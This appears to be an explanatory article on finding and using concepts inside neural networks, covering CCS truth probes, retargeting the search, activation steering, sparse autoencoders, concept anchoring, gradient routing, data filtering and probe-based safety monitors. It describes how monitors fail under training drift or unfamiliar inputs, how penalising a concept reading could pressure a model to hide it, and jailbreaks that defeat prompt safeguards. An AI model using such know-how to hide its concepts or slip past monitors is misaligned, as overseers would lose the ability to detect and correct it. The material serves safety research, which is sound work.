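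In their simplified version, a network receives English text as a sequence of pictures, one per letter, in an unknown "font". They scramble the pixels the same way in every picture so that the network can't use knowledge of shapes. The network has to detect the made-up word "fnord" without labelled letters or feedback on its answers. Grouping similar pictures doesn't solve this, because a handwritten "a" can look more like an "o" than like another "a", and grouping doesn't show which letter each group represents.

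The designer does know English, and gives the network a fixed table of how often each letter follows each other letter. An encoder turns every picture into 26 probabilities, *e*. Combining the probabilities for one picture with the table gives a prediction for the next:

*d*(next letter is *y*) = Σₓ *P*(*y* follows *x*)·*e*(*x*)

Training adjusts the encoder until these predictions match its output for the next picture better than its outputs for other pictures. Single-letter frequencies would not be enough, because "l" and "h" each make up about 3.67% of the text and swapping them would leave the frequencies unchanged. But "h" follows "t" about 14% of the time and "l" rarely does, so the swap would produce wrong predictions.

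Training often got stuck in poor solutions, so Pickett and colleagues ran it 64 times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that also requires no labels. On pictures of handwritten letters from Extended-MNIST, the encoder named 82% of characters correctly, compared with 3.8% for guessing. They then replaced the letters with photographs from 26 classes of CIFAR-100, so that apples stood for "a" and beds for "f". Accuracy was only 23%, because the small network could barely recognise scrambled photographs.

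The detector for "fnord" was right more than 99% of the time with handwriting and 85% with photographs, where guessing gives 50%. It could work with unreliable letter recognition because it added up the evidence from all five pictures. If it had needed to identify every letter correctly, it would have found only about 37% of the words at 82% accuracy per letter (0.82⁵). The comparison sequences came from ordinary text, so few would have been near misses such as "fjord". The designers also gave the detector the word's expected frequency.

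Pickett and colleagues also made the task easier by choosing a random picture for each letter, so only the letters connected one picture with the next. In a real recording, lighting, background and handwriting style would also carry over between pictures. The 26-by-26 table of frequencies would still favour letters over these, provided no other pattern followed the same frequencies.

### How many labels it takes to name a variable

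If structure can't identify the intended concept, a few labels might. The number required depends on how well earlier training has separated the concepts. Suppose a network has recovered the latent variables up to order and sign, and an engineer wants to know which of its numbers represents "cup". Every labelled picture eliminates the candidates that disagree with it. If a wrong candidate disagrees with "cup" on a share *ε* of pictures, it survives *n* random labels with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. To keep the chance that any wrong candidate survives below 5%, the engineer needs at most this many labels:

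| Share of pictures on which wrong candidates disagree | One wrong candidate | 1,000 wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 5% | 59 | 194 |
| 1% | 299 | 986 |

A thousand candidate concepts require only about three times as many labels as one candidate, but candidates that nearly always agree require many more. If grass appears in 99% of the pictures with cows and in 1% of those without, a few dozen random labels will probably not separate the two concepts, but one label on a picture of a cow on a beach would. This calculation assumes correct labels and a clear yes or no from each candidate. If some labels were wrong, the engineer would need more of them.

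If the variables are still linearly mixed, the engineer has to estimate a weight for each number in the representation. With 64 numbers and a constant, this takes 65 labelled pictures even if the concept is measured perfectly, unless a further preference rules out most of the weights. This is why the rotation method of Zheng and colleagues helped so much when labels were scarce.

The same idea can reduce the labelling needed for concept bottleneck models. These models predict a list of named concepts, such as "has wings", and base their final answer only on that list. They normally need labels for every concept, and they can learn the wrong concepts when two concepts usually occur together. Another approach first recovers the latent variables through causal representation learning, then uses a few labelled examples to match them with the named concepts. For linear matches, it is possible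 to calculate how many labels are enough to reach a chosen accuracy with high probability. For matches of any shape, the available guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit. Both guarantees require the first stage to have recovered the variables.

The labels that would help pick out truth are the hardest to get. To distinguish "true" from "what most people believe", an engineer needs statements on which the two differ and whose truth is known. Historical misconceptions can provide some, but people would mislabel any statement that everyone is still wrong about. Farquhar and colleagues add that labels record what people think is true, and even when people are right, the model may have learned something different.

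### Constraints that identify a concept

A simple way to judge a structural constraint is to look for another feature the system might have that would satisfy it equally well. Hänni, writing for a team of alignment researchers, proposed a general version of the approach behind CCS that makes this test easy to try. Researchers would write down the relations a concept should satisfy and search a model for features that satisfy them.

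Using more relations between statements can remove some ambiguities. CCS doesn't determine which of its two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever assignment was better. They also suggested using statements joined by "and". *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to make CCS fully unsupervised. If the probe gives opposite answers for A and B, one of them is false, so "A and B" must be false too. The probe's answer for "A and B" therefore shows which answer means "false". Hänni would require the feature to obey all the rules of logic or probability. That would exclude "mentions an animal", but not the consistent beliefs of a person whom the model can imitate.

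The same problem affects other concepts on Hänni's list. To find what a model values, someone could look for a feature whose value for a gamble is the average of its values for the outcomes, but the expected value of any quantity has this property. If a coin toss decides between winning two cups and winning four, the expected number of cups is three, whether or not the model values cups. Similarly, someone could look for energy in a model of a physical system by searching for a quantity that stays constant over time. But momentum may also stay constant, and then so does every weighted sum of the two.

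| Constraint | What else satisfies it |
|---|---|
| A statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | Any yes-or-no property of the question |
| The feature obeys all the rules of logic | Any consistent set of beliefs, including false ones |
| The value of a gamble is the average over its outcomes | The expected amount of anything |
| The quantity stays constant over time | Any mixture of constant quantities |
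| The labels are easy to predict from each other | Any concept that is salient to the model |
| Letters follow each other with the frequencies of English | Nothing that training found on the handwritten letters, apart from some errors |

The letter table works because it contains hundreds of unequal numbers from English text, and swapping any two letters would change some of them. The rules of logic are the same for every subject, so they contain no comparable information about which consistent set of beliefs is true. In experiments by Farquhar, Canavan and their colleagues, the methods usually found the most salient feature that satisfied the constraint. To single out truth, a constraint would have to connect the feature to facts that the imitated people get wrong, and someone would have to know at least some of those facts.

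## Using learned concepts to control a system

Engineers who can find a concept inside a system may be able to use it to control what the system does. The most ambitious plan of this kind is retargeting the search, which John Wentworth proposed in 2022. It assumes that the system decides what to do by searching for ways to achieve a goal, and that it represents that goal with its own concepts. Engineers would find the concept they want the system to pursue, such as "what the user intends", and write it into the place where the search reads its goal. They would no longer have to train the system with rewards and hope that it learned the intended goal.

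### Four premises of retargeting

The proposal works if four things are true:

1. The system has the concept that people care about, or other concepts from which they can build it.
2. People can locate that concept.
3. The concept keeps its meaning when the system optimises for it.
4. The system's behaviour comes from a search whose goal people can replace.

A system may have no concept that matches "human values", and the evidence that separately trained networks share concepts is strongest for broad categories. Wentworth expects that people would have to express the goal as a combination of the system's concepts. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values", so the first premise may hold for only some goals.

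Locating the concept is hard, as it is with truth, because other features can satisfy the same constraints. The best response is for people to label the cases on which the candidate features give different answers, then change each feature and watch what the system does. This works only for cases that people can judge. Retargeting also requires the exact concept, while other safety methods can use partial knowledge. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one could point out that the other's internal activity involves pathogens, even if nobody understood the rest of it.

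The third premise is doubtful because a search tends to pick plans whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores about 4.6 on average, but its true value is only about 2.3. If one plan in 500 has an additional error of 20, the search picks one of these plans 86% of the time, and that plan's true value is little better than average. A search over only ten plans would include such a plan 2% of the time, but otherwise the true value of its choice would average only about 1.1. Wentworth accepts that a nearly correct goal could be disastrous in a superintelligent system. He would prefer a goal that fails gracefully, and he expects engineers to repeat the retargeting as training changes the system.

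The fourth premise may fail because searching is slow, and training rewards shortcuts that suit one goal. The chess program Stockfish combines search with rules for judging which positions lead to a win. Most of those rules would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that a general search can produce its own shortcuts. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide for any starting point and any exit. People also often take on new goals, such as when they change jobs. He adds that a system without such a search may be less dangerous. That isn't very reassuring, since the system could still do plenty of harm with specialised skills.

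### What each kind of control needs

In most experiments on existing models, researchers add, remove or reserve one concept and measure what else changes, which is a more modest goal than retargeting. How good the concept has to be depends on what they want to do with it. In the table, a concept is separate if people can change it without changing others.

| Approach | What people do | What they need from the concept |
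|---|---|---|
| Retargeting | Make the concept the goal of a search | Recovery even in extreme cases, stability during training, and separateness |
| Steering and removal | Edit the concept's direction in a finished model | Recovery and separateness |
| Anchoring and gradient routing | Reserve a place for the concept during training | Some labelled examples; training then tries to make the concept separate |
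| Data filtering | Leave examples of the concept out of the training data | Examples that people or a classifier can recognise; no internal direction |
| Monitoring | Read the concept and raise an alarm | Recovery on the inputs that matter, and stability if training continues |

### Steering a finished model

To strengthen a concept with direction *v*, a vector of length one, engineers add *αv* to the model's vector *h*, where *α* sets the strength. To remove the concept, they subtract the part of *h* that lies along *v*, as in the celebrity-face test. Either edit also changes the reading of any concept whose direction overlaps with *v*.

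Suppose the model's vector is (1, 2), the direction for "cup" is (1, 0), and the direction for "fragile" is (0.6, 0.8). A concept's reading is the dot product of its direction with the model's vector.

| Edit | New vector | "Cup" | "Fragile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 1 | 2.2 |
| Add 5 times "cup" | (6, 2) | 6 | 5.2 |
| Remove "cup" | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.6 |
| Add (5, −3.75) | (6, −1.75) | 6 | 2.2 |

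The last edit raises "cup" by the same amount without changing "fragile", because it is perpendicular to the "fragile" direction. It has to be 25% longer than the simple edit, and it can still change any concept the engineer didn't think to protect.

In a real model, later layers transform the edited vector, so the overlap between directions only partly predicts the effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of these side effects. Sometimes steering towards behaviour A strengthened B, while steering towards B weakened A. Overlap can't explain this difference, because A overlaps with B exactly as much as B overlaps with A. Other methods still allowed the researchers to forecast many side effects before steering.

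Some concepts may be too closely linked to change one without changing the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a test outside language models in which neither age nor pathology could be suppressed independently of the other. A probe alone would not have revealed this problem, because both concepts were present in the model's vectors. The effect of steering also varies with the concept, the prompt's wording and the layer, and can weaken when the inputs change, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026).

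### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the largest early comparison of steering methods. For each test, they took 500 concepts from descriptions of SAE entries and tried to detect them in, or add them to, the output of two Gemma 2 models. For the methods that needed training, a language model wrote 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it. Another language model then gave each steered answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2, and an answer with a 0 on any of them gets 0.

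For detection, the table gives the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
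| SAE entry with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE entry greatly improved detection, but not steering. A direction that works well for reading a concept can work poorly for changing it, as with the mixed positions of the cup and the knife. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions.

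The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The steering test asked models to include a concept, while safety engineers more often want to suppress one. Prompting has an advantage here because developers train chat models to follow instructions. However, users can sometimes get around a prompt with a jailbreak, a message designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions of the entries partly explain the weak SAE results.

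Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on that last point. They matched SAE entries with the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches from each forum and layer, and tuned the steering strength for each entry separately. On several forums, the entries then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though worse than prompting. The entries were evidently more useful than their automatic descriptions had suggested. But the researchers chose concepts for which a good entry existed, which an engineer with a particular safety concern can't do. The method also needs labels, even though the SAE learned without them.

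Newer steering methods have not clearly overtaken prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured damage to language quality, other abilities, safety and reliability alongside the intended effect. On both models it tested, any method that edits the model's vectors and had a stronger intended effect than prompting also had more side effects. This result depends on how the researchers combined the kinds of damage into one score, but for safety purposes, measuring side effects too is a fairer test than measuring the intended effect alone.

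### Finding concepts nobody named

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. Detection and steering start with a concept that someone has already named. SAEs are at a disadvantage there because their reconstruction loses some of the information in the model's vectors, and many other methods work with named concepts. An SAE is more useful when the concept is the answer to a question, since nobody has to list the possible answers in advance. Examples of such questions are "What makes people click on a headline?" and "What does a language model represent after writing the first line of a poem?"

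This distinction fits much of the evidence, but simpler methods can find unexpected concepts too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs could expose misleading patterns and poor labels in a data set, then got similar results without SAEs. One method was to look at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. Training the probe requires a labelled task, so SAEs still have an advantage when nobody knows what task to set.

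A method that finds some unknown concepts may still miss others. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from a known list of features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The share may be higher or lower in real models, but the random seed also affects which entries appear in an SAE's dictionary, so a missing entry for "deception" is poor evidence that the model has no such concept.

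A more targeted method looks only for concepts that change a chosen behaviour. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, consider a model that judges from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on whether the biography describes a man or a woman. Sorting the biographies by the probability of "yes" then gives four groups:

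- people in high-paid occupations
- men in medium-paid occupations
- women in medium-paid occupations
- people in low-paid occupations

Only gender has to change to get from the second group to the third. The method compresses the model's vectors into a few numbers that predict the group. It also requires that, for each pair of groups, some examples differ in only one of those numbers. Goyal and colleagues prove that the method recovers the concepts, up to their order and scale, if each concept alone accounts for the difference between some pair of groups and the behaviour depends on the concepts in a suitably simple way.

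They tested this on real biographies with simulated answers, so they knew which concepts mattered. With vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.86 for keeping gender and occupation apart, where 1 is perfect. Predicting the groups without the extra requirement scored 0.05. The two SAE entries that best predicted the groups scored at most 0.49, and even entries chosen with labels for gender and occupation reached only 0.76. However, the researchers designed the simulated answers to satisfy their assumption, which favours their method.

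They then applied it to Llama's real refusals, after grouping prompts by how likely the model was to refuse. They found two directions, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. Nobody can check the assumption on real refusals, and they left steering along these directions to future work. Still, grouping inputs by behaviour is a sensible way to narrow the search, because a concept that affects refusals matters more to a safety engineer than one that only helps to reconstruct a vector.

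### Reserving a place during training

Engineers could avoid searching for a concept by deciding in advance where the network should put it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this on small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They scaled every vector *z* to length one and reserved the direction *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red. The training loss has three parts:

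loss = reconstruction error + separation penalty + anchor penalty

The separation penalty keeps the vectors from bunching together. The anchor penalty applies only to examples labelled "red" and is a multiple of 1 − *z*·*v*, so it is zero when the vector points in the reserved direction. About 83 labels among 96,064 training samples (0.09%) were enough, even though the labels were deliberately unreliable.

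The researchers then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red component while the network runs, without changing the weights. Ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write and read the reserved number. The table gives the increase in reconstruction error. An error of about 0.25 means that red comes out as mid-grey, and a random colour would give about 0.33.

| Network and edit | Red | Cyan | Purple |
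|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchored, ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Isolated, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Isolated, ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ablating the anchored network destroyed cyan as well as red, because nothing in training had prevented the two colours from sharing a number. In the isolated network, an extra penalty pushed every colour away from the reserved number early in training, and the anchor later drew red to it, which made permanent removal selective.

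These results come from the best of 60 networks in each experiment, which the researchers chose mainly for selectivity. Ablation was less consistent than suppression across the other networks. Colours are also an unusually simple test, because a network that must fit a colour into five numbers has little room for a second copy of red, while a language model could represent an anchored concept in several places. The researchers' follow-up post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, lists this way of bypassing an intervention as an open question and says the method still has to be tried on transformers. It also responds to the worry that training on internal representations teaches a model to hide its concepts, arguing that the anchor penalty only influences where the model represents red and doesn't discourage it from doing so. That seems right for the penalty itself, but a developer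 who later penalised the model whenever the red reading was high would create pressure to hide the concept.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which weights learn from which examples. Engineers add extra weights to the network and, during training, block gradients so that examples of the unwanted concept update only those weights. They delete the extra weights after training.

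Suppose the strength of a network's unwanted response is *a* + *b*, where *a* is an ordinary weight and *b* an extra one. Both start at zero, and training on unwanted examples pushes their sum towards 1. Ordinary training would make each weight 0.5, so deleting *b* would leave half the response. With routing, labelled examples update only *b*, so if every unwanted example has a label, *a* stays at 0 and deleting *b* removes the whole response. If only 80% have labels, the other 20% update both weights, and training ends with *a* at about 0.17 and *b* at about 0.83. Deleting *b* then leaves 17% of the response. Removing the labelled examples from the data instead would still let the network learn the response from the other 20%, eventually at full strength. In this simple case, routing works better when labels are missing because *b* already produces most of the response that the unlabelled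 examples would train.

Real networks don't reproduce this advantage automatically. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried to remove biology from a language model trained on Wikipedia while preserving its other knowledge. The original form of gradient routing offered about the same trade-off as a weak data filter but was much less efficient, ending training with about the same losses as the filtered model had after 20% of training. The paper's variant, SGTM, gave a better trade-off than the other forms of routing the paper tested.

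*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the method to models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier experiments. Missing labels matter even more in reinforcement learning, because a monitor has to judge the model's behaviour as training produces it, and a weak monitor will miss some of it.

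The company Guide Labs builds the concepts into the model itself. In its language model Steerling-8B, every output passes through a layer of explicit concepts that people can edit. According to Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), suppressing harmful concepts, or copying in the concept pattern of "I cannot help with that", reduced the rate of harmful answers to a set of dangerous prompts from 80% to 29%. The company says this worked better than fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples.

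These are the company's own figures, and the comparison involves two different base models. The announcement gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would have scored 0%, so the reduction alone doesn't show that the edits were selective. An engineer would need a way to detect harmful conversations before copying a refusal into only those.

### Leaving a concept out of the data

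Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a concept by removing examples of it before training. They need a classifier that recognises the unwanted documents, but they don't have to find anything inside the model. Suppose 100,000 of 100 million documents describe how to make a dangerous pathogen. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly removes 1% of the rest leaves 5,000 dangerous documents and discards about a million harmless ones. Many of those will probably be about related subjects, which is why *Beyond Data Filtering* measured biology-related knowledge separately from general knowledge.

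In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, then tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

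The result is encouraging for filtering out knowledge that appears in a limited set of documents. Deception is much harder to filter because it appears throughout novels, news reports and court records. A model trained without any examples of deception would also be worse at recognising it, and engineers may want to use that ability in a monitor.

### Monitoring a concept as conditions change

A monitor reads a concept without changing it, so overlap with other concepts matters less than it does for steering. But a monitor has to work on inputs its designers did not foresee. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with this, using monitors meant to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the monitors on some data sets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking for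 synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

An ordinary linear probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on new kinds of input. A single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. About 20 entries together could, but they did clearly worse on the new inputs, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

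The researchers had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful entries seemed less likely to pick up misleading patterns. One explanation is that SAEs discard useful information. When the researchers trained the linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar inputs but by 0.048 on new ones. Another explanation is that "harmful intent" is a mixture of many concepts in the model rather than a single one. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

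SAEs did help the researchers prepare the test. One of the most predictive entries responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training data contained questions. The researchers fixed this before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the same false clue and done worse on new inputs. Its near-perfect score therefore shows how well a probe can work on carefully cleaned data.

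A monitor with a good ranking score can also raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on unbalanced data like this, as well as on scarce data and data with wrong labels. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that SAEs did not consistently beat simpler methods under these conditions. They also warn that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on such tasks.

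If the monitor relies on a concept found without labels, its designers may not know which cases the concept covers. An entry that seems to mean "weapon" might miss a chemical recipe, just as the "starts with L" entry missed "lion". The examples that activate the entry most strongly won't reveal these gaps, because they are cases it already catches.

Further training of the model can break a monitor that worked well at first. Suppose a concept's reading averages 5 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An alarm threshold of 3 catches 98% of the harmful requests. If further training turns the concept's direction by 60 degrees and the old direction keeps half the signal, the average for harmful requests falls to 2.5 and the alarm catches 31%. The ranking score would still be 0.96, so an engineer who checked only that score could miss the failure.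 Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful requests but cause more false alarms. A new probe might recover the full signal.

Engineers can catch this kind of drift by testing the monitor on the same labelled examples after every round of training. They also need new examples for behaviour the model has just learned. For a rare concept that an SAE found without labels, they would have to collect and label examples before they could run the test.
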